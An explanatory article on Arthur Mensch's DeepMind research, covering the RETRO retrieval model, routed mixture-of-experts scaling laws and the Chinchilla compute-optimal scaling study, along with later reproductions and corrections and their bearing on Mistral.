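# Arthur Mensch's DeepMind research on RETRO and Chinchilla, and its place in Mistral's strategy

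## How language models were scaled before 2022, and Mensch's place at DeepMind

Arthur Mensch is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, which he founded in France in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Before that he worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he was a lead author of two papers on improving language models without simply making them bigger. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, December 2021) described RETRO, a model that looks up passages in a text database as it predicts text. Three months later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) calculated how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test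 the answer. Both papers went against the usual practice of laboratories at the time, which was to use nearly all of any additional computing power to make models bigger.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes each prediction from the preceding tokens through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, and their count, N, is the model's size. In training, the network predicts each of D tokens from those before it, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. The loss is the average error of these predictions. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because natural text is not perfectly predictable.

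The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model costs about 2N FLOPs per token. Training needs a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, and that pass costs about twice as much as the first. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added the two together to get 6N per token, or over a whole training run:

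C ≈ 6 × N × D

Gopher, the largest language model DeepMind had trained by the end of 2021, makes a convenient example. It has 280 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens:

6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOPs

The 6ND approximation is good enough for most purposes. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation separately, their totals were within 10% of it for models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. For Gopher, their more detailed counts give 5.76 × 10²³ or 6.3 × 10²³ operations, depending on the method.

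Because the formula multiplies N by D, the same compute can train very different models. Gopher's compute budget could also have trained a model with 140 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, or one with 70 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens. The formula doesn't show which of these would reach the lowest loss. The combination with the lowest loss for a given budget is called compute-optimal, and the only way to find it is to train many models and compare them.

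### The rule of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, were the first to do this on a large scale. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss followed simple power laws. With plentiful data, for instance, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of size cut it by about 5%, whatever the starting point. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law, and it is useful because a laboratory can fit it to small models and use it to predict the loss of large ones.

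They also found that large models learn more from each token than small ones do. This implied that a laboratory with a fixed compute budget should train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off. In their fit, the optimal model size grew with compute as C^0.73 and the optimal number of tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues give the best-known version of this rule, that a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the tokens. The two factors multiply to about ten, as expected if C is proportional to N × D. Kaplan and colleagues rounded them to five and two.

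They also noted that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than this because of hardware constraints. The leading laboratories stopped doing so after 2020. The table gives the model sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues collected, and the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOPs |
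|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 (2021) | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA (2022) | Google | 137 billion | 168 or 768 billion | 1.2 or 5.6 | 1.4 or 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

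The token count in the LaMDA row is unreliable. The preprint of Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper gives 168 billion tokens, while the conference version gives 768 billion. The second number may be a mistake, since the conference version also gives 768 billion for PaLM, a different Google model. *LaMDA* (2022) puts the dataset at 2.81 trillion tokens, but that is the text Google had collected, which may differ from the amount used in training.

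In the other four rows, model size tripled between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, to 530 billion parameters, while the token count fell from 300 billion to 270 billion. Under the scaling law, the 2.7-fold increase in compute over GPT-3 would have meant about 365 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. The law therefore only partly explains why developers trained on about 300 billion tokens, which was also a convention copied from GPT-3.

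DeepMind also had far more text than it used to train Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of about 2.35 trillion tokens, of which Gopher was trained on 300 billion, or 12.8%. DeepMind used the same 300 billion tokens for all six models in the Gopher family. The smallest, with 44 million parameters, was trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

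Labs had little reason to change course while larger models kept producing better results. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on roughly 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible, although scale improved logical and mathematical reasoning less than reading comprehension and fact-checking. But no one had checked whether the same compute could have produced a better model, and the rule used to justify building larger models was based on models less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

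### What the author lists show about Mensch

Mensch came to language models from applied mathematics. In *Creating a European AI unicorn*, a McKinsey interview from about a year after he left DeepMind, he says he did a doctorate in machine learning and functional magnetic resonance imaging (a way of recording brain activity), spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in mathematics, and then worked on large language models at DeepMind for two and a half years. He would therefore have joined around the end of 2020, after GPT-3 came out. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, the investor Elad Gil introduces him as a former staff research scientist at DeepMind.

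Mensch was one of the main contributors to RETRO but not one of its senior authors. He is listed second of 28 authors and is one of four credited with equal contributions, alongside Sebastian Borgeaud, Jordan Hoffmann and Laurent Sifre. Jack Rae, Erich Elsen and Sifre are credited with equal senior authorship. Mensch is also one of four corresponding authors. The four equal contributors signed DeepMind's public announcement of the model on 8 December 2021, and Borgeaud, Mensch and Hoffmann are the listed speakers for the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2022.

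Chinchilla lists Mensch third among its 22 authors. It again names him, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and Sifre as equal contributors, and his is one of three contact addresses in the conference version.

The author lists show that Mensch was one of four people who contributed equally to each paper. Neither paper appears to include a breakdown of who did what, and there is no record of which contributor first doubted the 2020 rule, designed the retrieval mechanism or chose the loss formula. Accounts of Mistral readily turn "co-author of Chinchilla" into something like "discoverer of the Chinchilla law", which the author lists don't support.

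Mensch told McKinsey that a small team at DeepMind was working on deep learning when he joined, and that his interest revived when he "did some interesting work to improve processes". He doesn't name RETRO or Chinchilla. He told Gil that the AI teams that invent things have always had four or five people. The core group on both DeepMind papers had four, though Mensch doesn't make that connection.

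The Gopher paper is the only place where DeepMind credited Mensch with a specific task. Its list of contributions names him and Jacob Menick for closed-book question answering, a test in which the model must answer factual questions without consulting any text. This is a modest credit on a paper with dozens of authors, but it shows that he was measuring how much knowledge a model stores in its parameters at about the time he was working on RETRO, which moves some of that knowledge into a database.

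### Routed models, or mixtures of experts

A month before the Chinchilla paper, Mensch co-authored a third study of the same general problem, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022). He is listed fourth of its four joint first authors. The paper examines what happens when a model has many more parameters than it uses at any one moment. Mistral later sold models of this type, so the paper is as directly relevant to his strategy as the two better-known ones.

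In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters, so a bigger model needs more computation per token. A mixture of experts avoids this by replacing a layer of the network with E separate versions of it, called experts, each with its own parameters. A small component called a router sends each token to one expert (or a few), and the others do not process it. Clark and colleagues did this to every second feed-forward layer, the part of the network that processes each token on its own. The total number of parameters then grows roughly in line with E, while the computation per token stays almost the same. N here counts only the active parameters, which are those used for any one token.

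The router is hard to train because choosing an expert is an all-or-nothing decision, and the usual training methods need quantities that change smoothly. The team compared three solutions. The first learns a score for each expert and uses a balancing step to spread the tokens evenly among them. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward the router for choices that lead to better predictions. The third and crudest involves no learning. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick the expert. The team trained 168 models across six sizes and up to 512 experts, including dense models for comparison.

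Routing lowered the loss at every size they tried. The first formula they fitted treated size and experts as independent, each with its own power law, and it went wrong for large models with many experts, where it predicted lower losses than the team observed. Adding a term in which the two interact repaired most of the error:

log L = a · log N + b · log E + c · log N · log E + d

For a model of fixed size, the loss now falls as a power of E, with exponent b + c · log N. (The final version also replaces E with an adjusted count, so that the benefit levels off when the number of experts is very small or very large.) The team fitted b = −0.108 and c = 0.009 for the best of the three methods, which uses learned and balanced scores. Since b is negative and c is positive, the exponent shrinks towards zero as N grows. At 10 million active parameters, the exponent is −0.045, so ten times as many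 experts cut the loss by about 10%. At a billion it is −0.027 and the cut is 6%, and at 100 billion it is −0.009 and the cut is about 2%.

The same coefficients can be used to estimate the size of the dense model that a routed model should match. With 128 experts, a model with 10 million active parameters should match a dense one of about 90 million, a model with 1 billion should match one of a little under 4 billion, and a model with 100 billion should match one of only about 150 billion. The formula predicts that experts stop helping at 937 billion active parameters for the best method and at about 85 billion for each of the other two. The first figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 200 billion parameters in total, most of them idle for any given token. Clark and colleagues were more cautious in their practical advice, recommending routing for any model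 of up to 1.3 billion active parameters, with 64 or 128 experts and one expert per token.

All of these numbers come from models trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of model size. If the tokens are spread evenly across 128 experts, each expert gets only about a billion, which may be enough for a small expert but too few for a large one. If so, part of the shrinking gain comes from short training rather than from routing itself. The team warned that the values hold only at that token count and expected the cutoff sizes to rise with longer training. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues made the same point about the routing study, writing that its fixed number of tokens was "potentially underestimating" the benefit. They also attributed part of the error in the 2020 rule to a fixed token count. Mensch co-wrote both papers, so the remark partly corrected his own work from a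 month earlier.

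## The RETRO retrieval model, December 2021

According to Borgeaud and colleagues, larger language models predict text better because they do more computation on each token and can memorise more of their training data. Adding parameters increases both, so enabling a model to memorise more facts also increases the computation needed to run it. RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) was an attempt to separate the two by keeping part of the knowledge in a text database outside the network, which can grow without adding parameters. Other researchers had already connected language models to databases, but their models had around 100 million parameters and their databases held at most a few billion tokens, compared with 1.75 trillion in RETRO's.

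### From input to prediction

RETRO takes in 2,048 tokens at a time and splits them into 32 chunks of 64. It then handles each chunk as follows:

1. BERT, an older Google language model, turns the chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
2. A search program looks for the database chunks with the closest embeddings, called the nearest neighbours. The search is approximate, which keeps it fast.
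3. For each neighbour, RETRO fetches the 64 tokens of the matching chunk and the 64 tokens that came next in the original document, 128 in all. It uses two neighbours in training and can use more afterwards.
4. A small two-layer network, the encoder, reads the neighbours. It also receives the main network's intermediate results for the input chunk, which help it pick out the relevant parts.
5. In every third layer or so of the main network, an operation called chunked cross-attention compares each token's current state with every position in the encoded neighbours, and adds in a weighted average of the positions that fit best.

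The neighbours of one chunk help to predict the next chunk, never the same one. For a token in chunk u, the model computes

P(token | all earlier tokens, neighbours of chunks 1 to u − 1)

The search for chunk u's neighbours uses all 64 of its tokens, including those the model has yet to predict, and the passages it finds may well contain them. A model with access to these passages while predicting chunk u would learn to copy the answers. It would also be useless for writing new text, because the search needs a finished chunk. The model therefore predicts the first chunk, which has no earlier chunk to search with, without neighbours. The team also excluded neighbours from the document the model was training on, because their continuation could be the chunk it had to predict.

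The continuations matter more than the matching chunks. In a test with a small model, the matching chunks alone gave 22% of the full improvement from retrieval, and the continuations alone gave 56%. If a passage in the database resembles the text the model has just processed, whatever followed that passage is a good guess at what comes next.

Searching by chunk makes a database of trillions of tokens feasible. An earlier method, kNN-LM, stores an embedding of 1,024 numbers for every token, which takes 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. At that rate, RETRO's full database would need nearly 7,000 terabytes. With one embedding per chunk, it needs 93 terabytes, and Wikipedia needs 0.2. The team also didn't train BERT any further, so its embeddings stayed the same and the team could look up every neighbour once, before RETRO's training began. When the trained model writes text,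 it searches once per 64 tokens, and each search takes about 10 milliseconds.

### What retrieval gained

The team trained four RETRO models, ranging from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and four matching models without retrieval, each on about 420 billion tokens. RETRO searched 600 billion tokens during training and the full 1.75 trillion in evaluation. The table shows the results on C4, a large collection of web pages, and on 23 Wikipedia articles that were new or heavily edited in September 2021, after the team had built the database. Results are in bits per byte, a form of the loss that can be compared across models that split text into tokens differently.

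| RETRO parameters | C4, no retrieval | C4, RETRO | New Wikipedia articles, no retrieval | New Wikipedia articles, RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 million | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 425 million | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Retrieval cuts the C4 score by 15 or 16% at every size, so the benefit doesn't fade as models grow, at least up to this scale. Borgeaud and colleagues compare it to multiplying the number of parameters by about ten on some datasets, but the multiplier depends heavily on the text. On C4, RETRO with 425 million parameters slightly beats the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, which is 16 times larger. On the new Wikipedia articles, RETRO needs 1.5 billion parameters to come close to the same model, which is less than five times larger.

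RETRO also performs better with a larger database. With 4 billion tokens to search, the largest model scores 0.78 on C4, no better than without retrieval. Its score improves to 0.71 with 900 billion tokens and to 0.66 with twice that many.

The paper's best-known claim, made in its abstract, is that RETRO performs comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on the Pile with 25 times fewer parameters. The Pile is a collection of academic papers, code, books, web pages and other text. The paper's chart compares RETRO with Jurassic-1 and Gopher but omits GPT-3, with the explanation that both of those models beat it on almost every subset. GPT-3's scores are in an appendix. By those figures, the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO beats GPT-3 on 13 of 16 subsets, Jurassic-1 on 10 and Gopher on 9. But DeepMind's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, which has no retrieval, also beats GPT-3 on 9 of the 16. Some of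 the 25-fold saving must therefore come from something other than retrieval, perhaps the choice of training data.

The team also added retrieval to already trained models by freezing their parameters and training only the new encoder and cross-attention layers, which make up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. This "retrofitting" needed 6 million sequences, or 3% of those used in pre-training, and the resulting models performed nearly as well as RETRO models trained from scratch. With retrieval switched off, a retrofitted model works exactly as it did before.

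RETRO did less well at answering questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short factual answers, the fine-tuned 7.5-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 45.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the ordinary model without retrieval. The best rival, a version of Fusion-in-Decoder, reached 54.7%. Both RETRO and Fusion-in-Decoder used passages from a search system built for question answering. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO relied too little on its encoder, and suggested forcing it to use the retrieved text more.

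### How much of the gain is copying

A model that can search its training data has an advantage if the test text is in that data, and the advantage can be large on Wikitext103, a standard test made of Wikipedia articles. Results are given in perplexity, a measure of loss in which a score of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A small retrofitted RETRO model had a perplexity of 18.97 when it searched Wikipedia and 3.92 when it searched the full database. The team had removed the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia and filtered out near-duplicates of test documents, but parts of the test text remained elsewhere in the database. They attribute the low figure partly to this.

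To measure the effect of leakage, the team compared each 64-token chunk of test text with its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and found the longest run of tokens they shared. They then recalculated the scores using only chunks whose overlap was below a set limit. RETRO's lead shrank on C4 and Wikitext103 as the limit became stricter, so it did benefit from leaked text more than ordinary models. It still led when no chunk shared more than 8 consecutive tokens with its neighbours. The team concluded that only "a modest fraction" of the gain came from leakage and that RETRO could generalise from what it retrieved.

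Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, disputed the second conclusion. They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter model and looked at individual tokens instead of whole chunks. For each token, they counted how many tokens in a row, ending with that one, also appeared in the retrieved text. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, and almost all of that reduction came from tokens that overlapped with the retrieved text. After a match of five tokens, the loss was 6% of its level for tokens with no match. For tokens that didn't appear in the retrieved text, retrieval made predictions very slightly worse on balance.

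The two analyses are compatible, because a chunk that passes the 8-token filter can still contain many shorter matches. Norlund and colleagues used a small model and about 2.5% as much data as DeepMind, but a larger database would probably offer more text to copy. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that RETRO combines retrieved passages with its own knowledge in some deeper way. It is weaker evidence against retrieval as a memory, since looking something up often means copying it. In one of DeepMind's examples, an article about a new novel, RETRO retrieved reviews of other novels and became much better at predicting the words "Publishers Weekly", which counts as overlap but is also what a reader would want from a lookup.

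### RETRO against ordinary GPT models

DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained models, so Wang, Ping and colleagues reproduced RETRO at Nvidia for *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a database of 330 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained ordinary GPT models on the same data with the same settings. Retrieval again improved prediction substantially, lowering perplexity from 10.18 to 8.10 at 1.5 billion parameters.

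Little of this carried over to other tasks. Average accuracy on nine standard tests, without fine-tuning, rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points depending on model size. The largest model's average rose from 60.0% to 60.5%. That gain came from a few tests, above all one on whether one sentence follows from another, where the score rose by 5.7 points. Five of the nine scores fell. RETRO's text was less repetitive and contained somewhat fewer factual errors. Wang and colleagues considered the approach promising, given that pre-training took about 25% more GPU hours, but for general use the accuracy gains look small for that much extra computation.

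Their most useful finding concerns Natural Questions, where their RETRO scored 40.9%, below DeepMind's figure. They then built a variant, RETRO++, that put the single best passage in the main network's input, next to the question, and left the rest to the encoder. Moving that one passage raised the score by 13 points, to 54.1%. An ordinary GPT model fine-tuned with passages in its input reached 50.9%, so pre-training with retrieval added about 3 points here.

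### Private text and deletion

RETRO's ability to copy is also a privacy risk. Language models can already reproduce parts of their training data, and Borgeaud and colleagues acknowledge that giving a model access to the whole dataset makes this worse. They also note the advantage that an operator can delete a passage from the database, or add newer text, without retraining the model. But RETRO trains on the same kind of text that it searches, so its parameters may also have memorised a passage, and deleting the database copy wouldn't remove that. The team suggested differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one example, but did not test it.

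### External memory in 2025 and 2026

The simplest alternative to RETRO is to put retrieved text in the prompt, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This works with an existing model and needs no encoder or cross-attention layers. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) found in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* that retrieving from a model's own training data improved results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as using about five times the pre-training compute. Models evidently fail to absorb much of their training data. This supports RETRO's premise, although the study didn't use RETRO's architecture.

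Prompt-based retrieval doesn't scale as RETRO did, however. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the reduction in loss on the correct answer:

gain = C × (N/10⁹)^−δ × (D/10N)^−ζ × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

R is the number of tokens in the database, and C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted to each benchmark. If δ and ζ were zero, the gain would be the same for every model, much as DeepMind reported. Both were positive on seven of nine benchmarks, so the gain shrank with larger models and longer training. By contrast, larger, better-trained models gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The benefit also levelled off early. At one database token per parameter, models typically had 91% of the largest gain observed, whereas RETRO's largest model had more than 200 and was still improving.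 One likely reason is that answering a question requires only a relevant passage, while predicting web text word for word is easier with a near-copy, which a small database rarely contains.

Other groups have kept the idea of building in memory during pre-training but replaced the text with learned parameters. At Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) criticise RETRO and similar systems in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* for storing raw text, which takes up a lot of space and is hard to scale. Their model fetches a small block of extra parameters suited to the topic. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on knowledge-heavy tests from 46.9% to 52.4%, using a 42-gigabyte memory and about 10% more computation. Putting Wikipedia passages in the prompt gave 49.2% with 70% more computation, although the researchers used a basic search system to find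 the passages, and the two methods work better together.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has a different design, Engram, which uses the last two or three tokens to look up an entry in a huge table of learned vectors. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a mixture of experts of the same total size and compute. Engram worked best when the table received 20–25% of the inactive parameters and experts received the rest. It improved MMLU scores by 3.4 points and scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 5.0, apparently because the early layers no longer had to piece together common names and phrases. An operator can read RETRO's database as text, but not the memory in either of these systems.

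*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Cornell University, comes closest to RETRO's original aim. It marks the facts in the training text and leaves them out of the loss, so the model is not trained to memorise them. The model learns instead to request a fact when it needs one, and the system inserts the retrieved words into the text. This addresses the weakness in RETRO's case for deletion, since a fact removed from the database should mostly be gone from the model too. A version with 360 million parameters roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions.

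The Cornell, Apple and DeepSeek papers and the study by Singh and colleagues all discuss RETRO as earlier work, but none names a Mistral model among RETRO's successors. This evidence is only indirect, but it gives no reason to think that Mensch brought the architecture to Mistral.

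## The Chinchilla paper, March 2022, and later corrections

RETRO added knowledge to a model without adding parameters. The Chinchilla paper returned to ordinary dense models and examined how to split a fixed compute budget C between model size N and token count D to get the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

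### Three estimates from 400 training runs

In the first method, the team trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and plotted training curves of loss against compute used. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the curve with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. They then fitted power laws to the results.

For the second method, the team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each, adjusting the number of training tokens so that every run used the same amount of compute. At a given budget, a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and tracked how its lowest point moved as the budget grew.

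The third method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. To find the best split, substitute D = C/6N and set the derivative to zero, which gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, adding 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as adding 1% more tokens. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

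The table compares the three results with the 2020 rule. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents.

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens | Parameters with 100 times the compute | Tokens with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5 times | 10.5 times |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8 times | 12 times |
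| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times | 3.5 times |

If size and data grow at the same rate, the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The first method gives about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion, which is where the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and more than 220 times Gopher's compute. The team repeated the second method on other data, and the exponent for model size was 0.50 on web pages and 0.53 on code.

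The three methods gave estimates of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the best model size at Gopher's compute budget, far fewer than Gopher's 280 billion. These estimates were long extrapolations, since Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets.

### A worked example

The coefficients that DeepMind published for the formula were slightly wrong, for reasons explained below. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated better ones at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI:

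L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The following losses are calculated from this fit, not measured. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.050 and the data term is 0.132, so almost three quarters of its avoidable loss came from too little training data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.081 and 0.075. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.031 to the loss and its extra data removes 0.057, so its total loss is 1.974, against 2.000 for Gopher.

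Chinchilla's estimated training compute (6ND) is about 17% higher than Gopher's, but that explains little of the difference in loss. Training Chinchilla on 1.2 trillion tokens would make the two compute budgets equal, and its loss would still be 1.978. By the same formula, an optimally sized model could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. A model with Megatron-Turing NLG's size and token count would reach 1.995 on DeepMind's data, hardly better than Gopher despite using 70% more compute.

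### The test against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla at the upper end of the recommended size range. Chinchilla has as many layers as Gopher, but each is half as wide. It is a quarter of Gopher's size, which makes it cheaper to run.

Chinchilla beat Gopher in almost every comparison. On MMLU it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on four. It also beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, but Hoffmann and colleagues gave that result less weight because Chinchilla's training text, four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include the test passages.

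The closed-book questions are the most interesting result in light of RETRO. Given 64 examples and no text to consult, Chinchilla answered 35.5% of the Natural Questions correctly, compared with 28.2% for Gopher. The RETRO paper had described extra parameters as the usual way to make a model memorise more, but Chinchilla recalled more facts with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. Gopher could apparently have stored much more knowledge than its 300 billion training tokens supplied.

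Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but its output was no less toxic. The team generated 25,000 passages with each model and scored them with an automatic classifier. The mean toxicity score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. On a test of whether a model links a pronoun to the right person, Chinchilla's accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher than Gopher's for female pronouns but only 3.2 points higher for male ones.

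As an experiment, the comparison has several weaknesses. DeepMind had only two large models to compare and trained Chinchilla once. It also changed more than the size and the token count:

- Chinchilla used a newer optimiser, AdamW, in place of Adam, and kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. In a trial with 680 million parameters, this setup clearly beat Gopher's.
- It had a slightly different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which helped with mathematics and chemistry.
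- The mix of training text changed a little.

Some of Chinchilla's lead must come from these changes, but the team did not measure how much at full scale. A smaller, cleaner test also favored DeepMind's approach. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, the 2020 rule gives about 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's first method gives about 2.9 billion. The team trained one model of roughly each size with the same proportions and settings, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

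The scaling runs also never went through their data more than once, so the results may not apply where text is so scarce that it has to be repeated. Chinchilla made less than one pass over most of its sources, but 1.24 passes over its main web collection and 3.4 over Wikipedia. The best model size grew a little more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law predicts, and the team warned that it might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

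Outside researchers could not check any of this on the model itself. Its model card, a standard description of a model's uses and limits, lists DeepMind researchers as the intended users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly."

### Why the 2020 answer was different

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. The first was the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually so that it is small by the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues applied one schedule, meant for about 130 billion tokens, to every model, and used the loss partway through to estimate the result of a shorter run. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a model with a shorter schedule would have reached. The second reason was that many of the 2020 models had under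 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had over 500 million. A slope measured on very small models may not hold for larger ones.

Later experiments did not support the learning-rate explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues approximated the 2020 setup and then corrected it one step at a time. They did more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for model size after each step on two collections of web text.

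| Step | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setup of 2020 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of training | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then lowered it to correct for batch size, the number of tokens processed per step.

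In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer of the model out of their compute count. This layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and omitting it understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the new study and about 90% for the smallest. Their warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models needed extra data to get past it. At small budgets, small models trained for longer therefore seemed best, and the best size seemed to rise faster with compute than it really did. The batches were also too large for small models, which trained for only a few hundred steps.

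Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of training, which DeepMind's explanation depends on, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final step reached DeepMind's answer with a constant learning rate. Decay had little effect on which model size was best, but it lowered the loss substantially, so DeepMind had good reason to use a matched schedule for Chinchilla.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but can be half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's loss formula, removed the embeddings from the count and simulated models in the 2020 size range. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's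 coefficients and 0.78 with Epoch AI's. They also trained five models of at most 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings. Switching from one schedule per model to several raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite of what DeepMind's account predicts.

The two studies attribute different shares of the gap to counting alone, and neither trained a model above a billion parameters. But DeepMind was right to distrust very small models, because the errors both studies identify shrink as models grow. OpenAI's rule, which encouraged laboratories to build models with hundreds of billions of parameters, resulted largely from how it had measured small models.

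### Mistakes in DeepMind's own fits

In the paper, DeepMind's third method gave an exponent for model size of 0.46, with an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs to justify, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. The published coefficients also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20.

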